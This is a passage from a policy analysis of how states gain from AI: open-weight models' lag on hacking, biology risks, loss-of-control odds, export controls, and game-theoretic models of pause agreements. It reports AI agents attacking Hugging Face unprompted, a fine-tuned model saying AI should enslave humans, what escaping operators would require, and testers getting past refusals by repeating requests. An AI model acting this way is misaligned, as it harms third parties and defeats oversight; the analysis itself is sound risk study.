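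Almost all of this evidence comes from companies describing misuse of their own products. Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases, and it has a commercial interest in persuading governments that less guarded models are dangerous. It also can't see how anyone else's models are used. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports that of the 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse in Anthropic's study, 67.3% had used AI to write malware and 6.5% to move through networks they had already entered. The firm adds that more skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid monitoring. The published cases therefore probably exaggerate how much a typical state hacker does with AI and may miss the most capable users.

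CNews reports that the Russian security company F6 counted nine state-aligned groups that used AI against Russian companies in 2026, up from two the year before. F6, which sells protection against these groups, infers the use of AI from traces such as the style of comments in malware.

### Tests of open-weight models

A government that loses access to Claude can download a model instead. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures how much hacking ability that government would lose. AISI gave two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. The easiest tasks suited somebody with a technical job but little security knowledge, and the hardest normally required ten years of experience.

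AISI also had the models attack simulated networks. The main network has about 20 computers, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Open-weight model | On short tasks | On simulated networks | Cost of one network run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier | About $46 |
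| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | About $1.19 |

The same network run cost about $85 with either Opus model. Safeguards barely hindered AISI, which repeated its request a few times when V4-Pro occasionally refused a task. In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models, so the gap has narrowed.

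These results apply mainly to badly defended targets. The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and even so GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 only up to step 11, then stalled. AISI also warns against using the four-to-seven-month lag to predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

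A later test suggests that free models still trailed on harder tasks. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and couldn't complete the hardest levels, The Decoder reports. It didn't refuse to help with attacks. A state using the best free model can therefore automate a good deal of ordinary hacking, but it is at a real disadvantage in breaking into software that rich companies defend carefully.

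### Biological weapons

AISI tested only cyber skills, and it cautions against applying the result to other fields. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI imitated what an attacker might do with the weights by training a copy further, with web access, on tasks involved in creating a biological threat. The copy still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released four months earlier and judged below its threshold for high biological risk.

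That is only modestly reassuring now. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models beat PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments, and exceeded the expert baseline by up to 60% on open-ended questions. AISI estimates that open-weight models generally lag the frontier by four to eight months. If the lag is similar in biology, a state could already download a model with that expertise.

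Answering questions about an experiment is easier than doing it. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation Active Site, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the difference could have been due to chance.

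The trial is useful for judging what terrorists could do but provides little evidence about governments. A state programme already has trained virologists, suitable laboratories and years to repeat failed experiments. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers and had no AI. Even if a trial found that AI turned novices into competent technicians, it wouldn't show that a state programme would gain much. AI could help such a programme by letting its experts plan, analyse and design faster. A fair test would compare expert teams with and without AI over many months.

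Anthropic found scientists in state-linked programmes who wanted that sort of help. In one case, a researcher in an unnamed country exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's filters confined the work to two old models, which mostly did clerical and analytical tasks. In another, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on viruses related to smallpox. In a third, researchers at a military institute were working on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The platform they used later switched to more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. A 30-day search of activity tied to adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

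Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and the same experiments could lead to vaccines. The cases show that capable researchers want to use AI, but not that it let them make anything they otherwise couldn't. If AI ever does, the danger will depend on whether it reaches a fixed level of capability, because a pathogen that spreads between people can cause harm without being better than anyone else's.

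### Losing control of a weaker system

A government could also cause harm it didn't intend, by building a system that acts against its own operators and that they can't stop. If m is the chance that the system seriously misbehaves, and u is the chance that nobody can stop it when it does, the chance of losing control is

m × u

A less experienced developer will probably have a higher m. It has fewer people who have seen these failures, and if it is hurrying to catch up, it may cut short the testing that would reveal them. A secret programme can't invite outside evaluators. Distillation could make this worse. Anthropic reports from its own experiments that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either, while the original model's safeguards don't carry over.

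Training a model for hostile work may also have side effects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to programming about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. A government that trained a model to write malware could get the same result by accident.

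But a less capable system should have a much lower u. To escape its operators, it would have to plan over many steps, hide what it was doing and keep its computing power while people tried to shut it down. A model that stalls a third of the way through an undefended network is unlikely to manage this. Suppose, for illustration, that a leading developer has m = 5% and u = 10%, and an outsider has m = 20% and u = 1%. The leader then has a 0.5% chance of losing control and the outsider 0.2%, although the outsider's system is four times as likely to misbehave.

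The comparison reverses if the outsider reaches the leader's present level without becoming more careful. With m still at 20% and u now at 10%, the outsider's risk is 2%. Arriving late could help it, since the leaders will have run similar systems for a year or more and may have published what went wrong. The leaders may also have better systems that can help contain an escaped one, which would keep u low.

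Autonomous weapons are an exception, because a weaker system can be more dangerous. The Russian drone designers used scraped combat footage to train their software to tell "enemy" from "friendly". A weaker system is more likely to confuse the two and kill the wrong people.

### Do Russia, Iran and North Korea gain much?

Sceptics can argue that these three states had able hackers, propagandists and weapons engineers long before chatbots, and that AI has added little to what they could already do. North Korea stole $1.5 billion from Bybit months before the earliest known case of state hackers using AI agents to carry out most of an attack.

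The threat reports give this view considerable support. IT Brew (2025) reported that in October 2025 OpenAI saw no evidence that its models were giving attackers new offensive capabilities. Attackers were mostly adding AI to tools they already used, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025). CyberScoop describes similar findings from Google about its Gemini models. One North Korean group used Gemini several days a week for technical support, and another used it to research jobs and salaries at cybersecurity and defence companies.

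More recent evidence supports this. The security company ESET found that state-linked groups active between April and September 2026 used AI mainly to speed up laborious tasks such as writing malware and building fake websites, according to БНТ Новини's *Изкуственият интелект отваря нови възможности за кибератаки, предупреждават експерти* (2026). Even Anthropic, which stresses the danger, writes that none of the cyber operations it described depended on a technique new to defenders.

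The sceptics are right about techniques, but that doesn't settle how much harm AI adds. Security companies used to slow Russian spies by learning to recognise their malware, because skilled people needed time to replace it. AI agents that rebuild the malware automatically remove much of that delay. Anthropic judges such gains by the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but it can't observe the same group working without AI, so nobody knows how many of the victims would otherwise have escaped. The October 2025 findings also predate the more autonomous systems that Google described a year later.

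How much a state gains from AI probably depends on what it lacked before. Russia's intelligence services already had programmers who could rewrite malware, so AI mainly saves them labour. Mali's intelligence service got a national interception platform from one consultant, and the engineers in Yemen used AI in place of software developers they apparently didn't have. The sceptical case is strongest for states that already had these skills and weakest for poorer governments and the armed groups they support.

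## What changes if the leading developers keep their lead?

An outsider state that relies on open-weight models gets each new capability some months after the leading developers have it. During those months, those developers' governments can prepare for the capability to spread and decide who else may use the best systems. A long enough lead might make international agreements on AI unnecessary, at least for a while.

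### How long is the lead?

One way to measure the lead is to count the days between the release of the first closed model to reach a given score and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with an index of general capability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were published on 4 November 2026, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. It was still the best open model on 3 December, when the lag had reached 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

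Other estimates are a little longer. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated 4.4 months based on the length of tasks models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The gap looks wider in hacking. AISI's tests in mid-2026 put the lag at four to seven months, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found six to seven months for Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 in October 2026.

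A lag in months can make the gap look smaller than it is. The lag is measured from the first closed model that did at least as well as the open one, and that closed model may have done much better. Epoch AI equates its four-month lag with 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a similar example from another index. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 reached that score, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

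Public benchmarks may also understate how far behind the followers are. According to *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, they understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests. But private testers often use outside companies to host the Chinese models, and poor hosting could lower the scores.

### Models that stay inside the laboratory

All of these figures compare models that people outside the companies can use. Suppose an open model matches a closed one L months after the closed one's release, and the closed developer had its model for h months before releasing it. The leader's real advantage over a state that downloads the open model is then

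L + h

For example, if L is 4 months and h is 3, the state is 7 months behind rather than 4. The follower that built the open model may also have kept it back for g months, in which case the follower is only L + h − g months behind.

Nobody outside the companies knows h, but it clearly isn't zero. In November 2026 Anthropic published new results in cryptography that it had found with unreleased Claude models, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026). Metz's *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* reports that an unreleased OpenAI system had solved a mathematical problem with a million-dollar prize two months earlier.

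The leading developers may never make their best hacking models generally available. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Zhipu was also worried about what GLM-5.3 could do, but it delayed releasing the weights by only two weeks while it tested safety controls and let selected security companies try the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

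A hidden lead would matter most if it helped the leaders get further ahead. Pilz and colleagues raise this possibility in a footnote. If AI becomes good enough to improve chips and algorithms, the leaders can use more and better automated researchers than anyone else, which would make their next models even better.

The published lags show no clear sign yet that the lead is growing. On Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months. That is hard to believe, because some developers of open models learn from the closed ones. Mozilla also campaigns for open models,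 which may bias its estimate.

Automated research would improve unreleased models first, so its early effects would be hard to see in released ones. The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in time stays constant. If the frontier starts to move twice as fast, a state that stays four months behind is twice as far behind in capability. But followers can also use AI for research, including their own newly published open models.

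### Time to find and fix flaws

AISI describes the lag in hacking ability as preparation time. Defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers find them with a free model.

Mozilla has gone further with this than most. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox, more than people reported in any month of 2025, according to Anthropic. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity and sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users in Firefox 148. It then got access to the stronger Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to much more capable models and to its engineers getting better at steering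 them and filtering out false alarms.

Attackers can work back from a fix to the flaw, as exploit_agent showed, so users aren't safe until they install the fix. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, to protect people who update late, but Firefox's code is public, so anyone can see what changed. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, the model turned 8 into working attacks. In October GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, did the same with fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. It produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

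So finding a flaw first isn't enough. The defenders benefit from the lead only if

time to find + time to fix + time to install < lead

Firefox can meet this condition because it updates itself, though it would be safer still if Mozilla shipped each fix as soon as it published the code. A hospital scanner that gets new software every two years can't meet it, whether the lead is three months or seven. The software developer jyn argues that AI can now find and fix flaws fast enough, and that installing the fixes is the hard part.

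Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Software companies used to settle for making attacks expensive, because removing every exploitable flaw seemed unrealistic. A decisive win depends on the defenders' model finding nearly everything that a weaker model could find later. If a program has 1,000 flaws that the weaker model could find and the defenders find 95% of them, 50 remain, and an attacker may need only one.

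Others think the preparation time has already run out. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four close allies. He reads it as an admission that nobody can keep AI's hacking abilities from malicious users any longer. He is probably right about poorly defended targets. But he was writing in June about models like GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. On Zhipu's own figures, GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at turning flaws into attacks.

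Free models help defenders too. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 while defending itself against OpenAI's agents, which broke into its systems in July. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* replies that a hospital can't change its tactics within a week the way a ransomware gang can.

### Why biology is harder to defend

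A software company can copy a finished fix to every computer for almost nothing, but a vaccine also has to be tested, manufactured and given to patients, and better AI mainly speeds up the design. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December. If AI had reduced the design time to zero, the vaccine would have arrived only a few days earlier.

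Pilz and colleagues give a related reason for pessimism. Even a very capable model that predicts protein shapes may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model. A lead of a few months doesn't help defenders much if attack is easier than defence at every level of capability.

The lead may also be shorter in biology, because some specialised tools take little compute. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein predictor, took about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3. One H100 chip could do AlphaFold's training in three days. A country with very few chips could therefore train such tools if it had the data and the biologists.

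In biology, a leading state would do better to use its months of warning to slow the spread of a capability. It could ask its developers to keep the relevant model closed, or require companies that make synthetic DNA to check customers' orders. Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments watch for capabilities that strongly favour attackers and prepare ways to restrict them before they spread.

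### When being ahead stops paying

A lead also loses its value on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a program that only has to recognise a fixed list of spoken commands and so gains nothing from understanding rarer words.

If model quality reached a ceiling, the leaders would still have more chips. A state that can run a hundred times as many copies of the same model as its rival can search a hundred times as much code for flaws, or read every intercepted message where the rival could read only one in a hundred. Pilz and colleagues expect this advantage to help defenders even after the gap in quality has closed.

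Leaders may also keep their customers after others catch up. People who use one company's products to write documents and search the web find it hard to switch, and a company with more customers can spread its costs more widely. A foreign ministry that has built its procedures around an American model might stay with it even when a free one is just as good, which would preserve some American influence. China could benefit in the same way. Mozilla found that seven of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were Chinese models with open weights.

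The quickest way for a developer to lose its lead is to publish its model's weights, because nobody can take them back. Both American and Chinese companies publish weights, as Amazon did with Ergo.

### Washington cuts off foreign users

A government whose companies are ahead can also decide who gets access to their models. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government export control directive to suspend all access to its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic then switched off both models for every customer, Americans included, and left its other models running.

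Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the US government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic understood that officials believed they had learned of a way to bypass what were presumably the models' safeguards. The government had not ordered a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, but Anthropic chose one to be sure of complying.

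Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. The suspension was temporary, but it showed every foreign customer that access could end in an afternoon. It would have been a clumsy way to pressure other governments, because it treated Britain and Iran alike.

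India and South Korea had already begun national programmes to build their own models, so the episode can't have caused those. Erez Askal cited it in arguing for Israel's plan, though he already wanted the money. Hacktron, a security company, explains its motives more clearly. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini say they test open-weight models partly because Washington might put export controls on a closed one. But they wanted a model to download and had no plan to train one.

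Many governments would probably choose the same way. Suppose a state has a chance p of losing access in a given year, the loss would cost it D, and an open-weight model would make up a share s of that loss. A programme of its own that costs K a year is worth paying for if

p × D × (1 − s) > K

Suppose D is $20 billion, K is $2 billion (the low end of Askal's estimate), and the suspension raised the state's estimate of p from 5% to 20%. Without a substitute, the expected loss rises from $1 billion to $4 billion a year, which is more than K, so the programme becomes worthwhile. If an open-weight model would offset 70% of the loss, the expected loss rises only from $0.3 billion to $1.2 billion, which is less than K, so the state is better off downloading the model. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that withholding access drives most outsiders to Chinese open-weight models first.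 They would start training their own if they expected the Chinese developers to stop publishing.

Threats to cut off access to leading models become less effective as free models improve. If the best free model is three months behind, a state that loses access to Claude is set back about three months. It may lose nothing on tasks where a better model wouldn't improve the results. Threats to cut off chip supplies are more effective because chips can't be downloaded.

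### What a rival might fear

A lead that matters in war or espionage is more alarming if it is secret, because the other side has to guess how large it is.

For several days in late November 2026, a rumour spread that a leading AI laboratory had broken 2048-bit RSA, the encryption that protects online banking and much else. Elon Musk said he had heard it from a few people. A government with such a method could have read other states' messages for as long as those states used RSA.

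The rumour was apparently wrong. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a newer kind of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. One paper described an attack that is faster in theory, but it would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). For keys of the size people use, the method is much slower than existing ones.

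Anthropic showed drafts to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing. This is a sensible way to handle a possible flaw because it gives experts time to check the result and prepare a replacement. To Beijing, it means Washington learns of such discoveries first. *AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界* (2026), in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, asked whether the results would have come out promptly if the well-known computer scientist Scott Aaronson hadn't written about the rumours. It also asked how to stop AI from becoming a secret weapon that lets a few countries read everyone else's codes.

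The papers couldn't settle that worry, because publishing one discovery doesn't prove there isn't another. Aaronson wrote that he had no firm information about more dangerous findings but couldn't rule them out. A government that suspects a rival has a decisive hidden lead may speed up its own work, or try to sabotage the rival before the rival can use its advantage.

### Could a lead replace an agreement?

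*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concedes that the United States may not need an international agreement if strict export controls on chips and very strong security for model weights preserve its lead. The US government could then control the most advanced AI with domestic regulation, without worrying that somebody abroad would build it instead, "at least in the short term". Pilz and colleagues also think that overseeing the few largest developers can address the most severe risks for a time.

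This argument is strong when applied to outsider states. None of them can train a frontier model now, and by the earlier estimates most couldn't match today's models on a modest budget for years. If American regulators could stop dangerous training at home, no outsider could immediately carry it out instead. The United States wouldn't have to persuade twenty governments to sign a treaty, or send inspectors to check compliance.

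The argument is much weaker for China. Chip controls slow Chinese developers, and good security may keep them from stealing American weights, but neither prevents them from publishing their own models. Zhipu itself decided to hold GLM-5.3 back for two weeks. Once it published the weights, every outsider state had access to the model, regardless of American law. The length of the American lead over the rest of the world therefore depends partly on decisions made in Beijing.

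A lead also makes the world safer only if the leader uses it to be careful, and the people who value the lead most tend to oppose such caution. When Kimi K3 came out in July, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that the United States couldn't risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The domestic regulation that is supposed to take the place of a treaty hardly exists yet. The White House's framework for checking new models for cyber risks is voluntary, and it reportedly doesn't cover open-weight models.

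A well-regulated American lead could probably substitute for an agreement with most of the world for a few years, but not for one with China. The two governments would need at least a shared rule about which models are too dangerous to publish, and both would need to do enough testing to apply it. Bessent's proposed agenda for their talks already touches on this.

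## If the leaders slow down, how soon could a defector overtake them?

A lead also gives whoever holds it room to slow down. The usual objection is that a rival who ignores the slowdown will take the lead. In September 2026 a reporter asked Donald Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or accept regulation. He replied that the United States was ahead of China, adding, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He also claimed that China would benefit most from an American slowdown (NDTV Profit, *'Traitors, Beware': Trump Blasts AI Critics, Dismisses Anthropic CEO's Call For Slowdown*).

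### The case for slowing down

Trump was responding to Dario Amodei, who had called for a slowdown the day before. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for one. First, AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, which could make progress too fast for people to understand or control. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaves no better could take over the entire internet.

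He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he argues that "an extra year or two" spent on safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of frontier developers. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a pause, in case the world needs more time, but did not ask for a pause itself. Some signed despite doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google, for example, thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked response, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

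David Sacks replied to Amodei that a company frightened by its own models could simply slow down. He told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. In July, the employees had said they doubted this would happen because every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

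Amodei accepts much of Trump's objection. He says a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and he wants tighter limits on chips and better protection against theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. He and Trump disagree about whether the United States can slow down at all without losing its lead.

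### If the leader stops and the follower doesn't

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much time a leader has, using a model of two countries, a leader and a follower. Capability runs from 0, where AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader would take 18 months to get from 0 to 1 at full speed, and the follower starts six months behind. Both figures are judgements rather than measurements, and come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

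The follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and by picking up the leader's ideas, which closes a share δ of the capability gap G every month:

follower's speed = a + δG

If the leader stops, the gap shrinks, so there is less and less for the follower to pick up and it slows down. In the simplest version, where a stays constant, it catches up after

ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months

Gan sets the values so that a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. This requires the follower to get 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. Nobody has measured that share. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months.

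The essay *America First* takes the same idea further. It suggests that if Chinese developers progress mainly by learning from American models, a slowdown by the United States alone would also slow China, without a treaty. The essay acknowledges that this is speculation. The evidence on distillation is too disputed to support a national policy, and in Gan's model even heavy dependence on the leader only doubles the time available.

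A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead much longer. In the model, the follower never overtakes if the leader keeps using at least 0.86% of its compute for capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. But a leader that slows this much gives the follower's less careful programme years to cause a disaster. The model's chances of a global catastrophe are:

| What the leader does while the follower races | If the first country to finish ends the danger | If the other country carries on regardless |
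|---|---|---|
| Races too | 80% | 99% |
| Uses 5% of its compute for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Stops for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |

These figures are so high because Gan assumes a 75% chance that the leader's own programme would end in catastrophe if it ran at full speed. The difference between the two columns matters more than the exact numbers. Slowing down alone helps a great deal only if the winner can stop the loser's AI from causing harm, and Gan doesn't explain how the winner would do that.

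By Gan's estimate, a leader that stops alone would therefore have roughly enough time for the first of Amodei's two extra years. To get the second year, it would have to keep some research going or persuade the follower to stop as well.

### Why the time runs out even if everybody complies

Suppose both countries stop capability research and continue safety research. The gap between them stays the same, but either could cheat. The other then has a limited time, which Gan calls the response window, to find out and restart its own programme. If the follower cheats, the window is the time it needs to reach the level where the leader stopped, minus any delay in restarting.

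A follower that starts cheating at the beginning of the pause catches up in 12 months. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A follower that waits until month 24 to cheat therefore has 16 times as much compute as it had at the start. Gan counts this as four times the research capacity, because extra compute has diminishing returns. That follower catches up in 5.7 months, even though neither country broke a rule before month 24.

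A shorter window requires better monitoring. If inspectors would find a secret programme m times a month on average, the chance that they find it within a window of w months is

1 − e^(−mw)

Gan gives each country a value of 2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for cheating successfully, 1.0 for an open race and 0.6 for waiting while the other cheats. A country caught cheating ends up in the open race, so cheating doesn't pay if

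e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

Cheating is deterred when mw is at least 0.383, which gives inspectors at least a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. This is enough because a country that is caught loses so much. But the agreement isn't very secure at that level, since a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. The window must therefore be at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9 months.

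| Months into the pause | Window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of cooperating after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

An open race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. They start to prefer racing at month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this switch to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If a country needs a month to restart its programme, the switch comes earlier, at month 14.8.

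The AI Futures Project has proposed an American and Chinese pause from 2035 to 2040, which is longer than any of these limits. The plan might still work if the agreement also froze each country's stock of chips. In Gan's model, the window shrinks only because the follower's capacity for research keeps growing, so a freeze would stop it from shrinking. In reality, outside research that made training more efficient could still shorten the window, just as more chips would.

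Gan chose the values for illustration and warns against reading month 18.9 as a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The model also counts being overtaken as a defeat, which may be wrong. If the follower cheats from the start of a three-year pause and nobody responds, it passes the frozen frontier, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6, because the follower's own research is only 13% as fast. So the follower wins by cheating only if it can do something decisive with a temporary lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) criticises Amodei on similar grounds. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei never shows how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination.

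The leader's threat to restart may not be believable either. If a race carried an 80% risk of catastrophe, a leader that caught the follower cheating would do better to keep waiting than to join in. The follower would know this, so monitoring couldn't deter it from cheating. With these risks, Gan finds that an agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made a race survivable and before monitoring becomes too expensive.

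### Closer rivals and shared safety research

Agreements between equally capable countries are harder to keep because a secret advance puts the cheating country ahead at once. If any lead were enough to decide the contest, no amount of monitoring would be enough. If the cheating country needed a lead worth 12 months of full-speed progress, an agreement could last until month 12.4, but it couldn't start if a six-month lead were enough. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which the countries would pay for only if monitoring became cheaper.

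China is probably closer to the leader than the follower in Gan's main example is. That follower's own research is only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow, whereas Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says America has about ten times as much compute as China. By Gan's formula, a country with a tenth of the leader's compute would do its own research about 32% as fast as the leader. Gan gives results for followers on either side of that speed. A follower at 27% catches up in 9.1 months and can be held to an agreement until month 8.0, and one at 42% catches up in 7.6 months and can be held until month 2.5. On these assumptions, an agreement with China would last a few months before it needed cheaper monitoring or a limit on chips.

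Shared safety research could help. Gan considers an agreement that requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, with inspectors checking that it does. Under this agreement, the chance of catastrophe after a 36-month pause would be 1.6% instead of 2.3%, about a third lower. Applying the same reduction to the game raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, and both countries will pay for more monitoring, so a window of 5.4 months is enough and the limit moves from month 18.9 to month 25.5. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

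### An outsider that starts 50 times behind

Most outsider states are much further behind than Gan's follower. Suppose one of them can put 10^25 FLOP into a training run, about what 10,000 H100s can do in a month, and the leaders stop at models that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The outsider can match those models once better methods have cut the compute needed to train them by a factor of 50. The middle column below uses the earlier formula for falling compute requirements. The last column assumes the outsider also doubles its compute every year.

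| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years to catch up with fixed compute | Years if its compute doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 6× | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 3× | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 1.5×, with limits on research | 9.6 | 3.6 |

Limits on research have to come with limits on chips. In the middle column, limits on research add six years to the wait at 3×, but an outsider could eliminate that delay by doubling its compute every year. Even with no improvement in methods, 10,000 H100s could perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about four years. Nobody would train a model for that long today, because it would be obsolete long before it was finished, but this would not be a problem if the leading models had stopped improving.

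A freeze would also make theft more rewarding, because a stolen frontier model would stay among the best in the world for as long as the freeze lasted.

Researchers who moved abroad to escape the limits would bring unpublished methods with them. Barnett suggests that governments keep track of researchers and regularly interview them about their work, but this fails once they move to a state that won't cooperate. But so few people can advance frontier AI that others would probably notice if a government recruited many of them for a secret programme.

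Overtaking would take longer than catching up, because beyond the frontier the outsider would have nobody to copy and no proof that its goal was achievable. Suppose the next important advance needed ten times as much compute, and the outsider's own compute stayed fixed. The outsider would have to wait another 2.1 years if better methods cut the compute required by a factor of 3 each year, or 5.7 years if they cut it by a factor of 1.5. Progress might be slower than 3× a year, because many of the people who used to find better methods would have stopped looking.

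The leaders would still have their chips. By the time the outsider could match the frontier with 10^25 FLOP, a leader that knew the same methods could restart with 50 times as much compute. The outsider would stay ahead only if the leaders didn't notice what it was doing or didn't want to restart.

### Who could overtake, and when

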